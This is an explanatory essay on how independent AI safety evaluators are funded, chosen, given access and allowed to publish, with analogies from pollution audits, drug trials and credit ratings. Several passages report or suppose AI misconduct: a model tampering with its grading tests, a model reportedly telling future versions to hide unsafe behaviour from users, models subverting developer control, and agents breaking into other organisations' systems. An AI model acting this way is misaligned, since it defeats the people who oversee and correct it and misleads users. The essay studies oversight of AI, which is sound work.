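- A model version counted as non-public if OpenAI had not released it by the proposed date of publication. A developer would presumably never release a version stripped of its refusals for testing, so results from that version could stay confidential even after the ordinary model went on sale.
- One excerpt ended the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI took only about 13 months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, so a finding could be free to publish long after readers needed it.

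A developer's right to check an evaluation for accuracy can also let it influence the evaluator's judgments. Correcting a wrong date is harmless, but a developer might also call it inaccurate to describe a safeguard as "weak". Brundage and colleagues would give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them unduly influence the conclusions. This rule is sensible if the evaluator makes the final decision about what counts as a factual error.

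To OpenAI's credit, it disclosed these terms voluntarily, and METR and Apollo published reports after its reviews. It has also moved closer to the evaluators' position. Under its September 2026 principles, as Reuters summarises them, developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing and disclose methods and conflicts, and assessors should control their findings while developers protect sensitive information. This leaves open what counts as sensitive. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that important intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, if a model learned to cheat because of an unusual training method, the method could be both a trade secret and the best evidence of the cause.

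Readers can better check an evaluator's independence when it is free to disclose the terms of its contract. An evaluator bound to secrecy about those terms might be fully independent but unable to prove it. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on a survey of 28 earlier works, proposes that reports include the auditor's identity, the scope, the methods, the resources and access, the safeguards on the process, and the arrangements for review. Readers could then see whether the developer chose the question or approved the text, and discount the result accordingly.

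### Punishing an unwelcome report

A developer that dislikes an evaluator's report can sue the evaluator, stop paying it or not invite it back. The last is the easiest, and outsiders can't easily tell it apart from an ordinary business decision. The letter calls for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that survives unflattering findings, but it doesn't mention future invitations. Brundage and colleagues propose legal safe harbours for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. The Frontier Model Forum's report and OpenAI's playbook include no comparable protection.

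Intimidation can work without anyone making a threat, as the Hugging Face investigators' concern about future invitations shows.

### The standards side by side

The table sets out each position briefly. AEF-1 appears as SecureBio applies it, and a dash means no specific rule.

| Part | AEF-1 | September letter | Brundage and colleagues | Apollo Research | Frontier Model Forum and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
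| Ownership | No developer control | No developer ownership or governance | Free from commercial and political influence | No investments from those it evaluates | — |
| Other business | Disclose conflicts | None that is significant | Disclose financial relationships | No side grants or investments | OpenAI: disclose conflicts |
| Question and method | Evaluator chooses the method | Protected if the method is reasonable | Auditor can set the criteria | Test specific safety claims | Forum: depends on the purpose. OpenAI: agree scope first, run a Codex baseline |
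| Access | Near-final model, and request one without safeguards | Same as highly privileged staff | Deep, in proportion to the assurance sought | Same as employees | Forum: minimum necessary. OpenAI: deeper when the test requires it |
| Editorial control | Evaluator | Evaluator | No undue company influence | No work that misrepresents its results | OpenAI: its approval in 2025, assessor controls findings in 2026 |
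| Redaction | Not to hide bad findings | Time-limited, on listed grounds | Public version may omit sensitive details | Removes sensitive information | Both: protect sensitive information |
| Disclosure of terms | Access and funding | Access and broader terms | Standard terms | — | OpenAI: contract terms confidential in 2025 |
| Movement of staff | — | — | Cooling-off periods in both directions | Recusal for financial interests | — |
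| Retaliation | — | Protection from lawsuits and loss of funding | Legal safe harbours | — | — |

The Frontier Model Forum says it is describing what its members do or are considering, not prescribing standards, so its silence on a point doesn't mean that developers would oppose a rule. Evaluators also disagree about how to handle conflicts of interest. The letter would ban significant outside business, while SecureBio discloses conflicts other than developer control and payment tied to results. Disclosure keeps more qualified evaluators in the field, but readers then have to guess how much the conflict affected the report.

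### Access and distance

An evaluator without inside access to the developer can publish freely but may miss the most important evidence. Inside access lets the evaluator see more, but the evaluator then depends on the developer to grant it again.

Suppose an evaluator detects a serious fault with probability *d*, and a detected fault reaches the public report with probability *r*. Readers then learn of a serious fault with probability *dr*. An outsider with *d* = 20% and *r* = 100% would tell them about 20% of serious faults. An insider with *d* = 80% and *r* = 50% would tell them about 40%, and so would be more useful even though half the faults it detects go unpublished. The outsider would do better only if the insider's *r* fell below 25%.

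A clean report is harder to interpret. If a share *p* of models have a serious fault and evaluators never raise false alarms, the chance that a model with a clean report is faulty is

*p*(1 − *dr*) / (1 − *pdr*)

With *p* = 30%, this comes to about 26% for the outsider, 20% for the restricted insider and 8% for an insider who always publishes. Readers who know about the insider's deep access but not the restrictions would think the risk was 8% when it was 20%. Deep access can therefore make a report more misleading if the evaluator can't disclose its terms. These figures may understate the problem, because a developer has the most reason to resist publication of the most serious faults. On the other hand, an insider can help the developer fix a fault that readers never hear about.

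Brundage and colleagues have a scale for the access side of this trade-off. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit can give:

- AAL-1 is the peak of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. At the lower levels, auditors rely more heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge a particular system.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company's risks. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
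- AAL-3 goes further, with auditors taking fewer assumptions for granted and examining more of the company. It is not yet feasible.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either.

On this account, even the best evaluations in January 2026 could not rule out that a developer had seriously deceived its evaluator. The levels also do not measure independence. An evaluator might examine a company at AAL-2 and then soften its report for fear of losing access, so Brundage and colleagues treat independence as a separate requirement.

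Using several evaluators would ease the tension, because one could work inside the developer while others tested its public models without needing its goodwill. The signatories of the letter also want evaluators to be able to state their disagreements with one another and with the company's staff. They describe embedded evaluation as a complement to broader outside access. This is sensible because evaluators who all depend on the same developer may all hold back criticism for the same reason.

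### An evaluator that passes some tests and fails others

Suppose a nonprofit called Fenwick tests a developer's new model for cyberattack risk and reviews how well the company monitors its internal agents. No developer owns or governs Fenwick. It chooses its own cyber tests, gets a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and writes its own conclusions. The developer can remove trade secrets from the report but not bad results, and Fenwick can flag what was removed.

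Fenwick, the evaluator, wrote part of the developer's monitoring software last year. The developer selects the monitoring records that Fenwick reads, keeps the contract secret and can end the arrangement without giving a reason. Fenwick's lead tester left the developer four months ago and still owns shares in it.

The Frontier Model Forum's report lists independent judgement, skills and security as qualities an assessor should have, so Fenwick's work on the monitoring software could count against it. But the report doesn't specify how much past work or what shareholdings would disqualify an assessor, so a developer could decide that Fenwick was independent enough. Apollo's rules would require the lead tester to stand aside. Fenwick would fail the letter's conditions on transparency and retaliation, and probably the one on other business, depending on how much the software was worth.

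Readers should still take Fenwick seriously if it reports that the model is dangerous at cyberattacks, because it had the access to find out and several reasons to keep quiet. They should have less confidence in a finding that the model is safe, though publishing the methods would let others check it. They should have very little confidence in a favourable verdict on the monitoring, since Fenwick would be judging its own software from records the developer had picked.

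Fenwick could replace its lead tester and leave the monitoring review to another organisation, but it needs the developer's agreement to publish the contract or secure its future access.

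## Does it matter who chooses and pays the evaluator?

AI developers usually choose, and sometimes pay, the outsiders who test their unreleased models. The strongest evidence on whether this affects the findings comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to send the state regulator a yearly audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year to measure air and water pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied this system. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

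The system already had some of the safeguards that people now propose for AI evaluators. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a reformed system for two years. The rest carried on as before. The reform had four parts:

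- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money raised for the study, which was enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

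The researchers also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system to test the accuracy of the ordinary audits. For particulate matter from boilers, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the re-checks found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of their readings in a narrow band just below the limit, but only 19% of the re-check readings fell there. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

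Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed system. Honest firms replacing dishonest ones therefore can't explain the improvement. An evaluator's record of honesty may also be less useful than we'd like for predicting how it will behave on different terms.

Plants in the reformed system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as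 cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst violations.

Every plant in the reformed system got the new payer, the random assignment and the re-checks, so the experiment can't separate their effects. There were too few plants to test each part separately. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but something else might have changed that year.

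Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If a pool pays but the plant still picks the auditor, the plant can shop for a lenient one. Without re-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and also take a bribe. Random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to cover any measurements.

An AI evaluator that hopes for another invitation is in a similar position to an auditor in the old system, but re-checks would be harder in AI. Two inspectors who measure the same chimney should get roughly the same number, while the American and British institutes honestly disagreed about whether o1 was better or worse at cyberattacks than the best comparison model. A second evaluator could repeat a fixed test on the same version of a model with the same tools, but that would not show whether the score amounts to a serious danger. Paying evaluators for accuracy on that judgement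 might just reward them for guessing what the re-checker will say.

The Gujarat auditors were also numerous, with 42 firms working in the first year, and little watched. AI evaluators are few and publish under their own names, so inventing results would be much riskier for them. If funding biases their work, it will probably do so in less obvious ways.

### Drug trials, credit ratings and nuclear plants

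Company-sponsored medical research has this less obvious kind of bias. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review, combined 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by sponsor. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

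The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their own results less often, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98), though only six papers examined this. But the journal version of the review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2018), found that sponsored studies did as well as the others on standard checks for random allocation, patient follow-up and selective reporting. They did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment.

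Some of the difference may be innocent, because companies have good reason to fund the products most likely to work. But a sponsor can also compare its product with a weak rival treatment, and a checklist of methods may not reveal that. Similarly, an AI developer could pay for a careful test of a convenient question.

The medical evidence is weakest on harm, the question closest to AI safety. The ratio for findings about harm was 1.37, but the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsorship might make a large difference in either direction or none at all. We therefore have good reason to discount sponsored claims that a product works, but much less direct evidence on whether to discount sponsored claims that it is safe.

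Credit ratings are closer to AI evaluations in that they are judgements about risk. Companies that borrow by issuing bonds commonly pay an agency to rate how likely they are to repay. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers had more business at stake.

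In another 2011 study, Griffin and Tang compared two teams' ratings of collateralised debt obligations, securities built from bundles of debt, within a single agency. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them, and the difference between the two predicted later downgrades. This suggests that the ratings an agency sells can be less accurate than those its own staff could produce. A large consultancy that evaluates AI models could reduce this problem by separating the staff who win contracts from the staff who write the findings.

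In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that required payment up front, so a borrower could not withhold the fee after seeing a rating it disliked. The borrower could still take its next bond to another agency. Similarly, when an AI evaluator refuses fees tied to its findings, a developer can't withhold payment because the findings are unfavorable, but it can still hire a different evaluator next time.

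But investors can eventually check a credit rating, because borrowers either repay or default, and an agency that is wrong too often builds up a visible record of mistakes. A safety evaluation is harder to check. If an evaluator calls a model safe and no disaster follows, the evaluator may have been right or the developer may have been lucky.

The companies that run US nuclear plants fund their own evaluator, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other plants, inspect each plant and report to the company that runs it.

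An industry can have good reasons to fund a strict evaluator if one company's accident would hurt all the others. A bad enough accident at one reactor could turn the public against every reactor. AI developers have some of the same interest, since a disaster caused by one company's model could bring restrictions on the rest. However, most of the founders of INPO, the nuclear industry's evaluator, were regional monopolies that lost little by sharing what they knew, while AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods.

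INPO also works alongside a government regulator that can shut a plant down, and no American regulator has that kind of licensing power over frontier models. INPO doesn't publish its plant evaluations. Secrecy may help operators speak frankly, so INPO could be a good model for helping developers fix problems, but not for telling the public how dangerous a system is.

### Where AI evaluators get their money

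METR, which takes no payment for its risk assessments, announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. CNBC (2026) compares this with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Donors may spread the $71 million over several years, however.

METR also turns down donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had earlier said in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to such donations if none came from senior decision-makers and they made up less than half of its funding. That limit would still have let METR depend heavily on people whose wealth was tied to the companies it evaluated, so the current rule is an improvement.

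Donors can have interests of their own. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, publicly questioned METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic. It also reports that some of METR's main funders are associated with effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. These links don't show that any donor changed a finding. But a donor who fears AI might prefer an alarming report, just as a developer might prefer a reassuring one, so an evaluator that refuses developers' money can still have funders who favor a particular result.

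A theft gave outsiders an idea of how much free model use METR gets from developers. In a post about its security, METR (2026) reports that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public models and used about $600,000 in free credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because it was used to running very large tests and partly because it wasn't paying for the credits, so there was no bill to limit the thieves' spending.

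With $71 million in funding commitments, METR could probably afford to pay for much of its ordinary model usage, but it would still need developers' permission to test unreleased models.

For-profit evaluators are growing as well. Vals AI, which tests how well models perform industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, according to CNBC. Its investors will presumably want it to find paying customers. If those customers are hospitals or banks that need to know which model works, they have good reason to want accurate results. If they are the developers, Vals AI will be in much the same position as a credit-rating agency paid by the companies whose debt it rates.

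Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work of its embedded evaluators. Anthropic said it did this because the work was urgent, and that in the long term money for evaluation should come from pooled or government sources. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an evaluator might ask itself "Is my business going to dry up?" before it publishes an unfavourable report.

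AISI and CAISI are funded by governments, so neither needs a developer's fee to survive. Brundage and colleagues put AISI's funding at £66 million a year, with more than 100 technical staff, and say that CAISI has substantially fewer resources. But both budgets depend on politicians, who may also want developers to invest in their country.

Funding can cast doubt on a result even if nobody interferes with the score, as happened with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to develop it, which Epoch AI did not disclose when it launched the benchmark in November 2024. The funding became public the following month, around the time OpenAI announced a record score for o3. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and outsiders could not check whether it kept its agreement not to train its models on them. FrontierMath is not a safety test,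 but a safety test would be open to the same doubt if the developer funded it and had the same access.

Epoch AI is now much more open about its income. Its *Funders* page lists OpenAI's payment for the benchmark and two more FrontierMath projects for OpenAI in 2026. One of these is an audit of the benchmark's data. Google DeepMind and xAI have paid for evaluations of models, and Anthropic has paid for a small pilot of a new benchmark. Epoch AI promises to disclose sponsorship and data access, and before taking on a project, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence.

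Epoch AI discloses the size of most large donations it receives, such as $22.7 million from the funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, but not the size of its payments from developers. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI provides 1% of its income or 20%. Epoch AI also holds AI and semiconductor stocks as part of a diversified portfolio, so it gains a little when the industry does well, whoever its clients are.

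### Would a common fund help?

In a July 2025 Tech Policy Press article, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund. Leading developers would each contribute about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million per company by the proposal's estimate. Philanthropists could also contribute. The Frontier Model Forum would help start the fund, but an independent nonprofit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society.

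The fund would choose and pay the evaluators. It would also decide who qualifies, move evaluators between companies after a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference. Companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

It matters a great deal that the fund, and not the developer, would choose. Suppose an evaluator has a chance *g* of getting its next contract with a developer after a favourable report and a chance *b* after an unfavourable one. If the contract is worth *V* to the evaluator, an unfavourable report costs it, on average,

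(*g* − *b*) × *V*

If the next contract is worth $1 million, and the evaluator has an 80% chance of winning it after a favourable report but only 30% after an unfavourable one, the evaluator expects to lose $500,000 by reporting bad news. A flat fee for the current job doesn't change this, because the loss comes from the next one. Paying evaluators from a common fund doesn't change it either if the developer still decides who gets the next contract. The fund would only stop the developer from offering a favourite evaluator a higher fee.

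If a lottery picks the evaluator, *g* and *b* are equal and the expected loss is zero. An independent body that chooses on merit could come close to this, as long as it doesn't penalize evaluators for upsetting developers. The same reasoning applies to an evaluator that takes no fee, except that *V* is then the value of being given access again.

| Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | What a developer can do after a bad report |
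|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Hire and pay someone else |
| A common fund | The developer | Ask the fund to pay someone else |
| A voluntary common fund | The fund's managers | Press the managers, or stop contributing |
| A compulsory levy | An independent body or a lottery | Restrict access, unless the law requires it |
| The evaluator's donors | The developer, by granting access | Withhold access next time |

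A voluntary fund would remain vulnerable to pressure from developers even if its managers chose every evaluator. If five companies contributed equally, any one of them could remove a fifth of the budget by leaving. The companies might also agree that an evaluator was too harsh, and none would have much reason to defend it. The proposal would give industry a say in how the fund is run, so the fund's independence would depend on who appoints the managers and whether developers can remove them.

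Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including regulators, insurers, business customers in high-stakes sectors and an industry-wide levy. They don't recommend any one of these, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. They think payment by insurers deserves particular attention, since an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. This makes sense for ordinary losses, but frontier safety evaluations are mostly about disasters. Insurers usually cap what they will pay, so they have less reason to care whether a disaster would cost ten times the cap or a thousand times.

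A lottery would also need several evaluators that can do the same job. Apollo Research specialises in deception and SecureBio in biology, so a fund could not swap one for the other. It could draw lots among the qualified organisations in each field, if there were enough of them. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's business. An AI evaluator might similarly stay with one developer for several model releases before the fund reassigned it.

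Gujarat also had the power to enforce audits, which money can't provide. A plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, so it had a strong reason to let in whichever auditor the researchers sent. A developer that dislikes the evaluator chosen by a voluntary fund can refuse to give it access to anything beyond the public model.

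## Can evaluators working inside a developer stay independent?

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let several evaluators work inside their companies with access to internal systems. These embedded evaluators can examine evidence that outside testers rarely see, such as records of a model's training. But they depend on the developer for much of their daily work, and the developer sometimes decides which employees they may talk to.

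### Why evaluators want to be inside

Suppose a model learns during training to earn high scores by tampering with the tests that grade its code. The developer notices and trains it to stop. An outside evaluator then tests the finished model and finds no tampering. The model may have learned to do the work honestly, or it may have learned to leave the tests alone when it expects someone to check. It would pass in either case. An evaluator with the training records would have a better chance of telling which it learned, because the records show what the developer rewarded and what the model wrote in its reasoning as its behaviour changed.

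UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, during training, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving instructions for future versions of itself, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An evaluator who tested only the released model would probably not have known about this if OpenAI hadn't disclosed it.

Developers also use their models internally before release. An unreleased model powered most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so a test in the last weeks before launch would have come too late. In 2025, OpenAI had already given METR relatively little time to test o3 and o4-mini. METR said afterwards that testing capabilities before release was "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself" (TechCrunch, *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*). METR intends to repeat its Frontier Risk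 Report periodically, whether or not a company is about to release anything.

Apollo Research's work at OpenAI shows what an embedded evaluator can add. Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its developer's control over it or its successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's list:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert control.
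2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
3. No model has tried to subvert control while in use inside the company.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

An outsider can test the second claim on a public model, but testing the first and third requires records that only the developer holds. The claims also depend on one another. A finding by Apollo of no attempted subversion in OpenAI's internal records would be much more reassuring if the fourth claim is true, because a model that could plan without revealing it in its reasoning might leave no sign of subversion in those records.

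### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to bringing in embedded evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same and promised "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

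The terms "employee-like" and "employee-level" are ambiguous because a developer's employees don't all have the same access. A salesperson may never see a training run, while a senior safety researcher can probably read the code, search internal documents and question the people who built the model. The signatories of the September letter on embedded evaluators wanted access like the researcher's. Anthropic said its evaluators would be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models, which is fairly close to what the signatories asked for.

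Later in the month, OpenAI named four areas for assessment and seven principles, one of which gives developers time to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers often give software companies time for the same reason, since publishing an unfixed flaw can help attackers. A delay makes sense for a method of getting past a model's safeguards, but the case is weaker for a finding that a model deceives its users, because customers may need the warning before the developer has a fix. A developer could also release the model during the delay, so a sensible rule would set a time limit and let the evaluator warn the public earlier if the danger were serious.

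Anthropic chose Accenture's AI business Faculty to lead its first embedded evaluation. According to Tom's Guide, Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. The investment gives Accenture the resources for a large evaluation team, but it also adds a shared project to the companies' existing business partnership. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not settled standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding when it made the announcement.

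Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Whether people can trust Faculty's reports will depend heavily on whether Anthropic must approve them.

### Who would control the reports?

By early October, the developers and evaluators were arguing over what the evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on, according to one of Reuters' sources.

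Anonymous sources in a negotiation may have their own reasons to talk, but the companies' replies support part of this account. Anthropic said that seeking significant control did not accurately describe "all" of its discussions, which leaves open that it described some of them. It gave Reuters two sets of terms:

- Evaluators that had worked with Anthropic before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published.
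- Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators, while they learned how its models worked and established a relationship with the company.

A new evaluator may well misunderstand an unfamiliar system, and Anthropic's comments could prevent mistakes. But the company could comment without having the power to approve the report. Under these terms, evaluators have the least freedom when Anthropic is deciding whether to trust them, so a firm that wants more work has good reason to make its first report agreeable. If Anthropic applies the terms for newcomers to Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, Faculty will not have the editorial freedom that Amodei described.

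OpenAI told Reuters that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, as it usually does, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. This is a real concession compared with the contract terms it published in 2025, which required written approval before publication. But OpenAI still has considerable power over the reports, because an evaluator inside the company will mostly be working with confidential information.

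The developers also wanted to stop embedded evaluators from taking secrets to competitors. One measure under discussion was to have a developer's employees watch the evaluators work. An observer could notice someone copying sensitive code, but would also learn which problems the evaluators were pursuing. Employees with complaints about the company might also be reluctant to raise them in front of a colleague. Logging what evaluators open and checking what they take out of the building would address much of the same risk while interfering less with their conversations with employees.

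METR has since made agreements with both companies. If the developers adopted the proposed ban on evaluators working at two of them at once, then presumably either the ban applies to individual staff rather than to whole organizations, or METR will have to finish one job before starting the other.

### METR at Anthropic

By mid-October, Anthropic had agreed to give six METR researchers employee-level access. Global Security Mag published comments on the agreement from three people at security companies. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it the best news he had seen all week and hoped it would become standard. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security compared it to letting a reviewer see how someone worked out their homework answers as well as the answers themselves.

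Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs also welcomed the agreement but thought six people were far too few. Anthropic had compared embedded evaluators with bank examiners, and Krell pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, whose members rotate. He expected a team of six with an employee's access to spend most of its time trying to keep up with the volume of documents that comes with it.

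Rotation would also reduce the familiarity threat, which is greater for people who share an office with a company's staff for months. An evaluator could replace part of the team every few months and have the report reviewed by someone who has never worked at the developer. But each new person has to spend much of a short assignment learning how the company's systems work.

METR's agreement with Anthropic is better for independence than Faculty's in two ways. METR takes no pay for its risk assessments, and it has worked with Anthropic before, so it should fall under the terms that let evaluators control what they publish. But METR also needs Anthropic's cooperation for its investigation of incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems. A dispute over one piece of work could make the other harder.

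### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo and Transluce have each described their terms.

| Term | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Staff | Six | Several, working on site |
| Access | Relevant code, data, training results and intermediate versions of models, limited to agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected alignment tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
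| Contact with employees | People OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names | Pre-approved researchers, according to Mother Jones |
| Approval of the evaluator's staff | Unclear | OpenAI approves them in advance |
| Pay | Unclear for this pilot; Apollo generally asks for a market rate | None; OpenAI covers computing costs and equipment |
| Redaction | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
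| Unreleased models | Apollo can test selected ones | Transluce can test at least one internal-only model, but cannot publish results on such models |
| Appeals | OpenAI's procedure for disputes | OpenAI's executives and a board committee, which Transluce can also approach directly |
| Disclosing limits | Apollo can explain its conditions and the effect of redactions | Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions |

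Transluce will study how well the tests that OpenAI runs after training detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. It can ask for more access during the study, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but it cannot publish findings about internal-only models, which include some of the findings the public most needs from an embedded evaluator. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests work well on a released model but miss deception in an internal one, it can publish only the first result. Readers could then trust the tests more than Transluce does. Transluce could warn them that its public report covers only released models, but they still would not know whether the missing results were good or bad.

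OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the full, unredacted findings, though the committee is part of the organisation Transluce is assessing.

The redaction terms also let OpenAI request the removal of nearly any piece of Transluce's evidence, because almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. Transluce can take a disagreement over redactions to the board committee, and it can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. A reader might therefore see a conclusion with little support and a note explaining why, which is more informative than a conclusion that Transluce had quietly weakened to match the evidence it could publish.

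Apollo Research attaches great importance to a similar right, which it calls "meta-transparency". It plans one report on the incentives that training creates and another on the remaining claims, and both will include questions it could not assess. OpenAI can redact evidence, and it can also withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. According to UA.News, OpenAI agreed not to hide data merely because it might be unfavourable. Apollo may still struggle to tell whether a security reason is genuine, particularly if it can't see the information.

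Apollo has unusually detailed rules about what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation. It can publish this information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning about a model. The engineer might be wrong or repeating what someone else said, so Apollo can reasonably look for confirmation. Under these terms, though, the quickest source is OpenAI, the company that the statement would embarrass. Apollo could instead look for the warning in OpenAI's records, if the agreed scope covers them. Journalists and investigators usually want confirmation too, but when two employees independently tell them the same thing, they don't normally need the consent of the organisation they are investigating.

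METR will carry out an alignment assessment of OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its behaviour. METR will be able to test intermediate versions of the model and read transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI says that, within the agreed run and resources, METR will set its own priorities and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment, of its monitoring.

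OpenAI chose the run, but a company looking for an easy verdict would probably have offered a smaller or older one. The freedom to change direction is also valuable, because the Hugging Face investigators substantially revised their account as they saw more data. But Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that the work is "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR may therefore do an excellent assessment of this run but be unable to answer its wider question about the worst that a developer's agents could plausibly do.

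Goodfire's pilot looks more like technical help for OpenAI than an independent evaluation, since OpenAI's researchers are the main audience. Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work. He relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could become more valuable on its own. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners care about staying separate, but if they might sell later, they have a large financial reason to stay on good terms with a possible buyer.

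### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

OpenAI's pilots don't give evaluators the employee-like access that Altman promised. Transluce says its own access falls short of that, and Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has approved. Boise State Public Radio reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any other employee who contacts it. An employee who wanted to raise a concern without their manager knowing would have good reason not to contact Apollo.

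Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Access would be useful because staff often discuss a problem on Slack before anyone writes a formal report. But it would also expose personal conversations, legal advice and plans unrelated to safety. OpenAI could let evaluators search only the channels used by the relevant research and security teams, which would give them most of the useful messages.

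Mother Jones objected to OpenAI's power to approve evaluators' staff and to set different terms for each organisation. Its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, so readers may want to discount its tone, but statements by OpenAI and the evaluators support much of its case. Approving staff is reasonable if OpenAI only excludes people who pose a security risk or have a conflict of interest. Transluce lists confidentiality as another ground for screening, which OpenAI could use to reject someone with a record of speaking openly about AI companies. A developer could give the evaluator's management its reasons for rejecting someone and let an outsider settle disputes.

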